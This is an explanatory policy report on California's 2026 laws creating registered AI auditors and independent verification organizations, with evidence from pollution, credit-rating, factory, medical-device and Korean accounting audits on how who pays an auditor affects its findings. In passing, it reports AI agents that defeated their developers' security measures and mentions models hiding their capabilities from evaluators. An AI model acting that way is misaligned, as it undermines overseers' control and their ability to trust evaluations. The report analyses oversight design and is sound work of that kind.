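On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that create separate tiers of AI auditor. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate some auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), a voluntary status for those with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

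The laws followed several failed attempts to make audits compulsory. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists Californian bills that lost their audit requirements, including the one that became the state's main frontier AI law in 2025. Business groups had objected that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and lacked standards. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and how. The groups had an interest in objecting, since their members would have had to pay for the audits, but evaluators also acknowledge the lack of standards.

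The register covers anyone who conducts a "covered AI audit", which assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an audit of whether OpenAI follows its framework would be covered. METR's study of how quickly Anthropic's research is speeding up probably would not be. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or conduct covered audits.

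To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, any accreditations, a description of its services and an operating procedure that refers to the standards it uses. The state does not test the auditor's competence and must say on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

The rules of conduct are stricter. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor may not audit a company if it has a financial, business or employment tie to that company that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such a tie. The auditor also may not evaluate anything it materially designed, built or operated for the company. For example, a firm that wrote a developer's biological tests could not audit them.

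AB 1405 has a cooling-off period for people who move from a developer to its auditor, but not for those who move the other way. An auditor may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the developer during the audit, but can do so as soon as it ends. An earlier version, described in the committee's analysis of *AB 1405*, would have made them wait 12 months. Restoring the wait would reduce the influence of a possible future job on the audit, but people with rare skills might refuse to audit if doing so barred them for a year from one of the few employers who want them.

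The auditor delivers its report to the developer, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to send it to the state. The report must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received, so it will at least record a developer's restrictions on the audit. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years. Its employees may report the auditor's breaches of the law to the state without retaliation, but the law gives them no comparable protection for reporting that a developer's model is dangerous.

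Licensed accountants can satisfy most of these reporting and independence rules by following their own profession's rules. If an accountant breaks the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. Accountants have long experience with independence rules, but few know how to tell whether a model is hiding what it can do.

### What an IVO has to show

Under the final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an organization applying to become an IVO must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The state agency must consider whether the applicant can assess risks, employs enough experts, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge market rates, but its fee may not depend on the result.

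Applicants propose their own methods because California has not settled on a safety standard. A draft from June 2026 would have created a seven-member commission to write minimum standards for obeying the law and advanced standards for going beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every use of AI. The final law drops the commission and has the agency convene working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers' engineers will therefore help shape the rules for the assessors of their own companies. The state needs their knowledge, but the agency will have to notice when they favour a test that their companies already pass.

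The law also leaves unclear which evaluators can become IVOs. It defines an IVO as a type of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits. But it also lets an IVO register without auditing compliance with state law. An evaluator such as SecureBio, which may never check legal compliance, will want the agency to settle whether it qualifies.

The state will learn little about particular developers from IVOs. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods, governance and relevant funding, but not on its findings. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, taking into account conflicts of interest, misrepresentation, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and failure to follow appropriate standards.

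### What a developer gains from an audit

The clearest benefit to developers is in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the developer had an audit under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq calls the exact meaning unclear but interprets it as suggesting that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. If a terrorist used a chatbot to make a weapon, the developer could point to its audit as evidence that it had taken care, but a jury could still find it negligent.

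The first version of the bill offered developers much more protection. According to a digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had exercised reasonable care, and the victim would have had to prove otherwise. Even a certificate based on a superficial audit would then have been valuable. Under the final law, such an audit may not help the developer much, because a victim's lawyer can ask who chose the auditor, how much it was paid and what the developer withheld from it. This gives the developer some reason to hire an auditor that a jury would believe.

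An audit may also reassure customers, insurers and investors. Mondaq advises investors to ask what an audit found and how the company fixed any problems. The agency must try to avoid duplicate work by accepting audits done for substantially similar rules. A developer certified to ISO/IEC 42001 could perhaps reuse part of that work, but a certificate for its management procedures should not replace an assessment of its models.

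### The September order and the November report

Newsom sped up the scheme nine days after signing the laws. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that had defeated their developers' security measures. The order moved the deadline for IVO criteria from January 2028 to 1 May 2027 and for the register from January 2029 to 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029, because an executive order cannot change a statute.

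In the order, Newsom also asked experts whether frontier developers should have to host an IVO on site. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that the IVO would conduct regular audits and evaluations. Anthropic invited METR voluntarily, but this requirement would make hosting an auditor a legal duty. It is hard to reconcile with SB 813's test of whether an IVO is free of "operational or management dependence" on the developer. METR's embedded team at Anthropic has the same problem. The state could reduce the dependence by guaranteeing access in law, as the federal government does for nuclear inspectors.

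Random Lengths News reports that the proposals under consideration included having third parties write developers' safety plans. AB 1405's ban on self-review would prevent an auditor from auditing a plan it had written, so each developer would need two outside bodies, although there are barely enough qualified people to staff one per developer.

The state's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposed making independent verification compulsory and licensing the IVOs. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed IVOs would turn state standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would also consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself. In October, METR employee Rif Saurous told a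 state senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers.

| | Registered auditor (AB 1405) | Designated IVO (SB 813) | Licensed IVO (November proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer use one? | Only if it wants, or another law requires, a covered audit | No | Yes |
| What does the state check first? | That the auditor has supplied the required information | Expertise, methods and independence | Expertise and independence |
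| Who selects the auditor? | Developer | Developer | Perhaps the state |
| Who receives the findings? | Developer | SB 813 does not specify | State regulators, unredacted |
| How does the auditor lose its status? | Removal for breaking the law, after notice and a chance to correct the fault | Suspension or removal under procedures still to be written | Loss of licence |

The November proposals would therefore replace much of the accreditation model with a reporting line to the state, and perhaps state selection of auditors. They need new legislation. One would fund public computing through a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors, which would add more to the price of a long, thorough audit than to that of a quick one.

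Other states are interested too. Virginia approved a bill on a framework for IVOs in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's listing for the bill.

### Private rules, and who wants them

Evaluators have also written their own rules. In late 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that includes METR and Transluce, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions of independence, access and transparency for outside evaluations. Unlike accreditation, it covers the terms of the evaluation as well as the fitness of the evaluator.

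AEF-1 could strengthen evaluators' position in negotiations with developers. If METR alone insists on the right to publish, a developer can choose a less demanding evaluator. If most respected evaluators insist on the same minimum, the developer has to accept it or explain why it chose an evaluator that didn't. But the Forum has no legal power to make a developer open its systems, and its voluntary standard is effective only while members are willing to turn down work. The members also wrote the rules they will be judged by. A public accreditor could adopt the standard and check whether evaluators follow it.

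Some of the people calling for accreditation would profit from it. Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, objected that the White House accord of September 2026 calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to make them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality reviews, and recommends accreditation where appropriate. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, according to the article, so compulsory accreditation would give it an advantage over newer rivals that are not yet accredited.

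Her criticism of the accord is still correct, and she points out that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. An authority should be more careful with her industry's advice on which qualifications to require. Rules that reward years of certifying management systems would favour firms like Schellman, while rules that reward published research on deceptive models would favour METR and Apollo Research.

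Anthropic also has an interest. Its June 2026 policy proposals suggested exploring a licensing system for evaluators, and pooled or government funding so that no evaluator would depend on a single developer. Licensing could give Anthropic more credible evaluators, but it could also burden smaller competitors. Pooled funding would benefit Anthropic less, because it would reduce a developer's influence over its evaluator.

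### The case for competing verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the fullest theory of licensed private verifiers in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would decide what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI developer would have to buy the services of one of these regulators but could choose which. The government would check whether the regulators achieved the outcomes and could take away their licences.

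Hadfield and Clark argue that governments cannot write detailed rules fast enough for AI and struggle to hire people who could. Private regulators could pay higher salaries, attract investment and try different methods. One might watch novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with the chatbot's help, while another might look inside the model for dangerous knowledge. If both methods met the government's target, developers would favour the cheaper one, and competition would make safety less expensive. They recognise that competition could also make regulators lax, and rely on government oversight to prevent this.

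Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, supports a similar system. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that verifiers could establish the technical facts while elected governments make the political choices. Developers would join voluntarily and receive some protection from lawsuits in return. His scheme is weaker than Hadfield and Clark's in one respect, because the developer with the worst safety case can stay out.

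Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on California's November report, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The report's compulsory licensed verifiers are closer to her scheme than SB 813's voluntary ones.

### Would developers pick the quickest and cheapest?

Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that verifiers would do the minimum the government demands and compete on speed and cost, because those are what their clients want. A verifier that did more would lose business. Scholl compares verifiers to the credit rating agencies, which banks chose and paid before the 2008 crash.

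Customers would not necessarily push developers to choose strict auditors. The buyer of a building wants a strict fire inspection because a fire could hurt the buyer. But most victims of an engineered epidemic would not be the developer's customers, so a company choosing a chatbot has little reason to pay extra for one with a better biological safety case. Some buyers might even prefer a lightly checked product because it gets new features sooner.

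Freedman and others reply that a lax verifier can lose its licence. Scholl answers that penalties for auditors tend to be small or late, citing the $745,000 fine for accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He adds that governments have deliberately spared large accounting firms.

Suppose a verifier's licence is worth $100 million in future profits, and a developer that brings in $10 million of profit a year threatens to leave unless the verifier is lenient. Giving in is profitable unless it creates more than a 10 percent chance each year of losing the licence. If only a catastrophe would expose the verifier, and the annual chance of one is 1 percent, the expected loss from giving in is $1 million a year. A tougher rule on revocation would not help much because, however many people die, the verifier cannot lose more than its licence and its other assets.

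The result changes if the authority looks for leniency before anything goes wrong. Suppose it repeats a quarter of all audits, detects half of the lenient ones among them, and revokes the licence each time it does. A lenient verifier's annual chance of losing its licence rises to 12.5 percent, and it no longer gains by giving in. If the authority spares half the offenders because it has too few other verifiers, the chance falls to about 6 percent and giving in is profitable again.

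California's current laws make it hard for the authority to do this. The Government Operations Agency can investigate a registered auditor after someone alleges a violation, but a developer and an auditor that treated it leniently have no reason to complain, though some of the auditor's employees might. SB 813's annual reports would show whether an IVO's methods sound sensible, but not whether it applied them strictly to a client it was afraid to lose. Giving the state unredacted findings, as the November report proposes, would make the threat of revocation much more credible, provided that the state employs people who can recognize lenient findings.

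Randomly assigning verifiers would meet Scholl's main objection, since developers could no longer choose their own. He argues that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests, but this seems too strong. Verifiers could still compete on quality, as Stein and colleagues expect state-appointed auditors to do, if the authority gave more work to those whose audits produce the same results when repeated. But verifiers would have less reason to keep costs down, and the authority would need a good measure of quality.

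Scholl also doubts that verifiers could keep technical facts out of politics, since vaccines are still a political issue despite evidence that they are safe. That is a fair objection to Freedman's larger hopes, though it applies at least as much to government testers.

### How a certifier missed the wrong silicone

The European system for medical devices shows what can go wrong when a manufacturer hires an approved certifier. Before a company may sell a breast implant in the EU, a "notified body" must assess the implant. Notified bodies are usually private firms designated by a national authority. The manufacturer chooses and pays the one that assesses its product.

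Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French implant manufacturer, hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland in 1997. PIP told TÜV that it filled its implants with an approved medical silicone, but filled most of them with a cheaper industrial one. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors came. TÜV never examined PIP's business records or tested an implant. Comparing purchases of the approved silicone with the number of implants sold might have exposed the fraud.

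After surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures, French officials inspected the factory in March 2010 and found the unapproved material. By then about 300,000 women around the world had PIP implants. In 2013 a French court sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

The US Food and Drug Administration visited PIP's factory in 2000, when the company wanted to sell saline-filled implants in the United States, and sent it a warning letter listing serious manufacturing faults. The comparison with TÜV is imperfect, because the FDA inspector was looking at a different product and did not discover the silicone fraud. Still, a single visit by a public official found problems at a factory whose quality system TÜV was certifying.

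Nobody has shown that TÜV went easy on PIP to keep its fee. The criminal court treated TÜV as a victim of the fraud. Courts have disagreed about its civil liability. Germany's highest civil court rejected one patient's claim in 2017, while a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. The European Court of Justice had ruled that the old law did not generally oblige a notified body to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. The body had to act only if it had evidence that something might be wrong. A certifier could therefore follow the rules and miss the fraud, and more thorough checks would have cost its clients more.

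The EU first told notified bodies in 2013 to make unannounced visits. A new Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, goes further:

- Notified bodies must make unannounced visits at least once every five years and test samples of the devices.
- A lead auditor may not normally audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.
- A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and must disclose earlier refusals and withdrawn applications.
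- Experts from the European Commission and other countries help to assess the notified bodies, so a lenient national authority can no longer designate one on its own.

These changes make it harder to hide a fault or shop for a lenient certifier, but they also contributed to long queues. Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies.

An AI developer could do what PIP did and show its auditor a chatbot with stronger safeguards than the one customers use. The auditor could catch this by opening an ordinary customer account under another name and repeating some of the tests. It could also compare the developer's records of computing use with the training runs listed in the safety case, much as TÜV could have compared the silicone PIP bought with the implants it made. AB 1405 and SB 813 do not require either check.

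## Do auditors find less when the audited company chooses and pays them?

PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, and TÜV missed the fraud, but nobody can say whether the fee contributed. That would require knowing what TÜV would have reported if someone else had hired it. Researchers have made roughly this comparison for Indian pollution audits, American bond ratings, factory inspections and Korean company accounts. Most of these studies suggest that auditors are more lenient with clients who pay them. However, the effect ranges from very large to undetectable, and in some industries it is hard to tell what an honest auditor would have found.

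### When honest reporting pays

Suppose an auditor has found a serious flaw and is deciding whether to soften the report. If it reports the flaw plainly, it may lose future business from the client. Call the value of that business F, and the added chance of losing it after bad news d. The expected cost of honesty is then d × F. If the auditor softens the report, somebody may find out. Call the chance of that s, and the penalty P, which includes fines, lost clients and damage to the auditor's name. In money terms, honest reporting pays when

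s × P > d × F

Suppose an auditor expects $5 million of future business from a developer. A bad report would raise the chance that the developer drops the auditor by 40 percentage points (d = 0.4), and a softened report would have a 5 percent chance of ever being exposed (s = 0.05). Reporting honestly would then cost the auditor an average of $2 million in lost business, so the penalty for an exposed softened report would have to exceed $40 million to make honesty more profitable.

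Few AI evaluators have $40 million to lose. If this one has only $10 million to lose, including the value of its reputation, the chance of exposure would have to rise above 20 percent to outweigh the temptation to hide bad news. Alternatively, the law could make it harder for the company to drop its auditor. If reporting bad news raised the chance of losing the client by only 10 percentage points, a $10 million loss would roughly balance the temptation even with a 5 percent chance of exposure.

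Each model of auditing changes different terms:

| Model | Cost of bad news (d × F) | Chance of exposure (s) | Penalty (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary baseline | High, because the developer controls the next contract or the next model | Low, because confidentiality hides most of the evidence | Mostly reputation |
| Government-appointed auditor | Low, unless the auditor hopes for a job or other work from the developer | Depends on whether anyone repeats the work | Loss of public appointments |
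| Regulator-accountable auditor | High, unless the law restricts dismissal | Higher if the regulator reads drafts and working papers | Legal penalties, if the regulator uses them |
| Accredited auditor | High | Low, unless the authority repeats audits | Loss of accreditation, and so of every client who needs it |

F need not be money. For METR at Anthropic, it is access to the company's systems.

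Many auditors report honestly even when it loses them money, so when the condition fails, an auditor is tempted to soften its findings but may never do so. The condition also assumes that auditors know when they are softening a finding, which some psychologists dispute.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 its High Court has required heavily polluting plants to hire auditors, who measure emissions in three seasons of the year and send a report to both the plant and the state's pollution board. The board certified auditors and could strike off those who filed false reports. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these rules, a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200, which was much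 less than it cost to take the measurements. The board trusted the reports so little that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the board on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, they changed four things:

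- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit. Plants in the other half reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same places, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges could not compete for these plants' audits.
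- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges back-check some plants in the unchanged half, to see how honest the ordinary system was. Auditors there had falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported 7 percent of plants above the limit, while the back-checks found 59 percent. Auditors also reported 73 percent of plants at 75 to 100 percent of the limit, just low enough to attract little attention, while the back-checks found only 19 percent in that range.

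Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have cleaned up for the day, which may explain part of this gap. But the assigned auditors also made appointments, and their readings were much closer to the back-checks. At their plants, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, from roughly 29 percent of readings to 5 percent. Several audit firms worked in both halves at once and reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on attracting more honest firms. The improvement was incomplete, since assigned auditors still placed 39 percent of plants just inside the particle limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

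About six months after the last audits, emissions from the plants with assigned auditors were 0.21 standard deviations lower than emissions from the unchanged half. Some of that difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the unchanged half. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because moderately dirty plants risked little from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70 percent of cases when it found a plant at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases when a plant was less than one and a half times over.

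Gujarat's regulator already certified the ordinary auditors and received their reports. These safeguards resemble parts of accreditation and of a reporting line, but they had not stopped the false readings, because hardly anyone checked the auditors' work and the plants still chose and paid them.

### Why nobody knows which change worked

Every treated plant received the whole package, and the experiment was too small to test each part separately. Random assignment reduced d in the incentive condition, back-checks raised s, and accuracy pay and the risk of losing a better-paid job raised P. Together, these changes made auditors much more honest, but the results don't show how much each one contributed.

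Duflo and colleagues also think that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the extra money or share it with the plant. If the plant still chooses its auditor, the auditor can profit from a reputation for leniency even when someone occasionally checks its work. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of laboratory tests will be tempted to skip them.

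The researchers found some hints about the effects of individual parts of the treatment. Reported pollution at the treated plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. But at about that time each auditor also learned how its first-year readings scored under the new formula, so the jump may partly reflect auditors' discovery that their accuracy was being measured. There was also tentative evidence that auditors in the control group reported more accurately after a back-check at one of their plants, although their pay did not depend on accuracy.

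The researchers tentatively estimated that the scheme cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though the benefit figure was mostly guesswork about the harm that pollution does. They warned that two years was too short to see whether auditors would learn to collude with the people who checked them. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the pollution board reformed its system in 2015. Its new guidelines required random assignment of auditors and a second check of their work. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* describes these requirements as part of what the experiment had tested.

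### Bias that auditors don't notice

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) focuses more on auditors who believe they are being fair than on those who knowingly invent readings, as some did in Gujarat. Written after the American accounting scandals of the early 2000s, it proposes "moral seduction theory", which holds that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. In this account, the pressure builds gradually, and each small concession looks reasonable beside the one before.

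The bias arises partly because people look for flaws in evidence they dislike and accept welcome evidence more readily. Memory adds to it. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010) gives the example of an auditor who persuades a client to keep her firm by saying she can help the client succeed. When she later has to judge whether the client will survive the year, she remembers her sales pitch more easily than the arguments against it.

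Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore reported a test of this idea in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2002. They gave 139 professional auditors several ambiguous accounting cases. They asked half to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half to imagine working for an outside party that did business with the company. Those who imagined working for the company were about 30 percent more likely to decide that its accounts followed the rules. They had no real client or fee to protect, so the imagined role alone was enough to influence their judgement.

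Auditors may also fear what bad news would do to the client. *Ethical Dilemmas in Auditing* tested eighty experienced auditors from international firms with a hypothetical case and found them reluctant to warn investors about a struggling client because the warning might bankrupt it. An auditor of an AI developer could be similarly reluctant to report a finding that would halt a product millions of people use. This reluctance is harder to recognise as bias because it comes partly from a decent concern.

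Auditors' answers to hypothetical cases are weak evidence of how they behave at work, where colleagues review their files and courts may read them. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997) nonetheless claimed in its title that auditors cannot be independent when the audited company chooses and pays them. The accounting profession holds that they can still be objective enough for others to rely on. Duflo and colleagues regard their experiment as a test of whether better incentives can overcome auditors' ties to the companies they audit, and auditors did change their reports when the incentives changed. But the experiment also removed most of those ties, and auditors have little room to deceive themselves about a pollution reading.

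If the bias is unconscious, heavier penalties will do little, because an auditor who sincerely believes the report won't think they have done anything punishable. Weakening the auditor's ties to the client would help more, as would having someone with no stake in the client read the same evidence. Back-checks could also reveal the bias to the auditor.

Moore and colleagues argue that such conflicts survive well-known scandals because the public eventually loses interest, while the firms with money at stake keep lobbying. In 2002, for example, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission recommended requiring companies to change their auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the rule.

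### When bond issuers started to pay

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and a higher rating lets the borrower pay less interest. American agencies used to earn their money by selling ratings to investors. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

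*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's charged issuers throughout this period, while S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers in 1974. Before the switch, Moody's gave the higher ratings. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the two no longer differed. Both agencies rated the same bonds, so a general improvement in the economy can't explain why S&P alone became more generous.

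The average rise was small, about a fifth of one rating category. It lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only on bonds that probably brought higher fees or whose issuers particularly needed a better rating. This fits the condition, because F was larger for those bonds. Duflo and colleagues cite similar findings from later years. When two agencies rated the same company and only one charged issuers, their ratings differed more if the agency that charged had more of the issuer's business at stake.

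However, a higher rating is not necessarily less accurate. An issuer that pays an agency may also give it more information, which would raise the ratings of companies with good news to share. Later research supports this explanation. The more optimistic ratings from agencies that charged issuers were associated with higher profits in later years, and those agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after they switched to charging issuers. Bias could still explain part of the rise, since an agency can learn more from a client and also rate it too generously. Researchers need to see which companies later fail to judge how large that part was.

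Ratings paid for by their readers can be biased too. An investor who already owns a bond wants it rated highly. In experiments summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants tilted their ratings towards the position their investor client held. They did so less when the rated company had sophisticated investors, who were more likely to notice. An AI evaluator paid by someone other than the developer could have a similar problem. An insurer that had already covered a developer might prefer a reassuring audit, and a foundation that gives money because it is worried about AI risks might be more willing to fund alarming findings than dull ones.

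### Factory audits and the person who has been there before

Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories use child labour, lock the fire exits or underpay workers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyses 16,795 of these audits, which one of the world's largest firms in this business conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

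Auditors reported 8 percent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did, a drop from about 6.5 violations an audit to 5.9. The researchers compared audits of the same factory at different times, so lasting differences between factories do not distort the result. They also controlled for the number of auditors, their training and how often the audit firm had audited the factory before.

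Payers were not randomly assigned. The brand usually decided who would pay, and managers told the researchers that it did not base the decision on the factory's record. But if brands did let factories pay once conditions had improved, auditors reported fewer violations at those factories partly because there were fewer to find. A missing first-aid kit and a locked exit also count as one violation each, so the totals don't show whether auditors left out serious findings or trivial ones.

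The brand also usually decided which factories to audit, and factories seem to have chosen their own auditors in only a small minority of cases. The 8 percent therefore mostly reflects who paid the auditor. The effect might well have been larger if more factories had also been able to choose a lenient auditor.

Auditors also found 4 percent fewer violations when their team included someone who had audited the factory before. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors look where they looked last time and come to see things as the managers do. The difference remained after controlling for who paid, so having someone other than the developer pay would not protect resident inspectors or embedded evaluators from this effect.

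Both effects are small compared with that of training. Audit teams found 0.14 more violations for each additional course their best-trained member had taken, so four or five courses corresponded to about the same difference as changing the payer. Surprise visits uncovered only slightly more violations than announced ones, and that difference may have been due to chance.

### South Korea's assigned auditors

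In South Korea, the regulator chooses the financial auditor of some companies, but the company still pays. The Financial Supervisory Service has assigned new auditors to problem companies since 1991, according to *New Auditors' Decisions for Released Firms from the Mandatory Auditor Designation Rule*. In 2019 the country added a second rule that also covers healthy companies. A company chooses its own auditor for six years, then the regulator chooses one for the next three. Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* reports that the two rules together came to cover half of all listed companies.

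Research on the older rule disagrees. In *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021) compared years when the regulator chose a company's auditor with years when the same company chose its own. The assigned years were no better on any of four measures: how many hours the auditors worked, how often they qualified their opinions, how often the company just reached its profit targets, and how much of its profit rested on unusual estimates by managers. They conclude that the results cast doubt on whether a client's power to hire and fire auditors threatens independence at all.

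This is the most direct contrary evidence, but the regulator assigned auditors selectively, often because a company was in trouble, and a company in trouble has more reason to make its finances look better than they are. Accounts checked by a stricter auditor in a worse year could therefore look no more reliable than accounts checked by a lenient auditor in a good year. Other Korean research found that assigned auditors gave stricter opinions. *The effects of auditor designation by the regulator on auditor decisions* (2020) also concluded that assignment may improve audits of companies that try to manage their earnings, but called for more research.

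The 2019 rule should give a cleaner test, because a company's turn to be assigned an auditor comes whether or not it is in trouble. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, found better reporting under assigned auditors, measured mainly by earnings smoothing, which means making profits look steadier than the business is. But an analysis of 980 observations from Korea's main stock market in 2019 and 2020 found no significant effect on another common measure of accounting quality after allowing for other differences between companies.

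*주기적 감사인 지정기업과 자유수임 기업의 감사품질 및 지정기간 종료의 효과*, a Korean-language comparison of assigned and freely chosen auditors, found that audit quality fell after the three assigned years ended and companies could choose again. The drop may have happened because the new auditors didn't yet know the companies, not because the companies chose them, since companies that changed auditors for other reasons had audits of much the same quality as those whose assigned period had ended.

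South Korea's Financial Services Commission asked researchers from the Korean Accounting Association to evaluate the reforms, and they found no clear improvement in audit quality, according to Asia Business Daily's *Dimmed Accounting Reform*. The reforms had also introduced standard audit hours and audits of internal controls, so even a clear improvement would have been hard to attribute to the assignment of auditors. When the commission was considering changes to the rule in 2023, Asia Business Daily's *Periodic Auditor Appointment System '6+3' Remains Unchanged After Surgery* described the research so far as insufficient.

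The costs of assigning auditors are clearer. Audit fees rose sharply, and according to the Korean Accounting Association's study, assignment had weakened companies' bargaining power. A company that must use a particular auditor can't threaten to go elsewhere. The Gujarat experiment avoided this by fixing the fee in advance.

Companies also complain that, although accountants specialise by industry, the regulator may assign them one who has never worked in theirs. A participant in a discussion published by Asia Business Daily as *Conflicts Arise Over Periodic Auditor Appointment System After New External Audit Act* said that a new auditor needs one to two years to get to know a large company. If so, an assigned auditor spends much of its three-year term learning. Companies have an interest in saying this, but it is plausible, and it would apply more strongly to a frontier AI developer, whose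 systems change within months.

### What carries over to AI

The evidence is clearest in Gujarat partly because researchers could check the auditors' readings. A second team could put a probe in the same chimney and compare the result with the legal limit. Bond ratings take longer to check because researchers have to wait to see which borrowers default. In Korea nobody repeated the audits, so researchers had to infer their quality from patterns in the accounts, and they still disagree after years of work. Researchers would mostly face the same difficulty in judging AI audits.

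Some parts of an AI safety case can be back-checked. For the chatbot's biological safety case, a second team could put the same laboratory questions to a stored copy of the same model and compare the scores. An auditor who had misreported the scores would run a real risk of being caught, as in Gujarat. But if the two teams disagreed about whether the help the chatbot still gives is "meaningful", their disagreement would not prove to an outsider that either team had softened its report.

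For such questions of judgement, s stays close to zero whatever the regulator does, so the expected penalty is too small to deter auditors. That leaves the other side of the condition, reducing what the auditor stands to lose by giving an unwelcome opinion. Unconscious bias can also affect opinions most when the evidence is ambiguous. Both points favour taking the selection and dismissal of auditors away from the developer, more so for the parts of a safety case that depend on judgement than for the measurable parts. This is an inference from theory and from other industries. Nobody has tested it on AI auditors, and the mixed Korean results are a reason to treat it as tentative.

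Paying auditors for accuracy would work poorly for the same questions. An auditor who earned a bonus for agreeing with a second auditor would try to guess the second auditor's opinion. The most reliable guess is the conventional view, but a safety audit is most valuable when that view is wrong.

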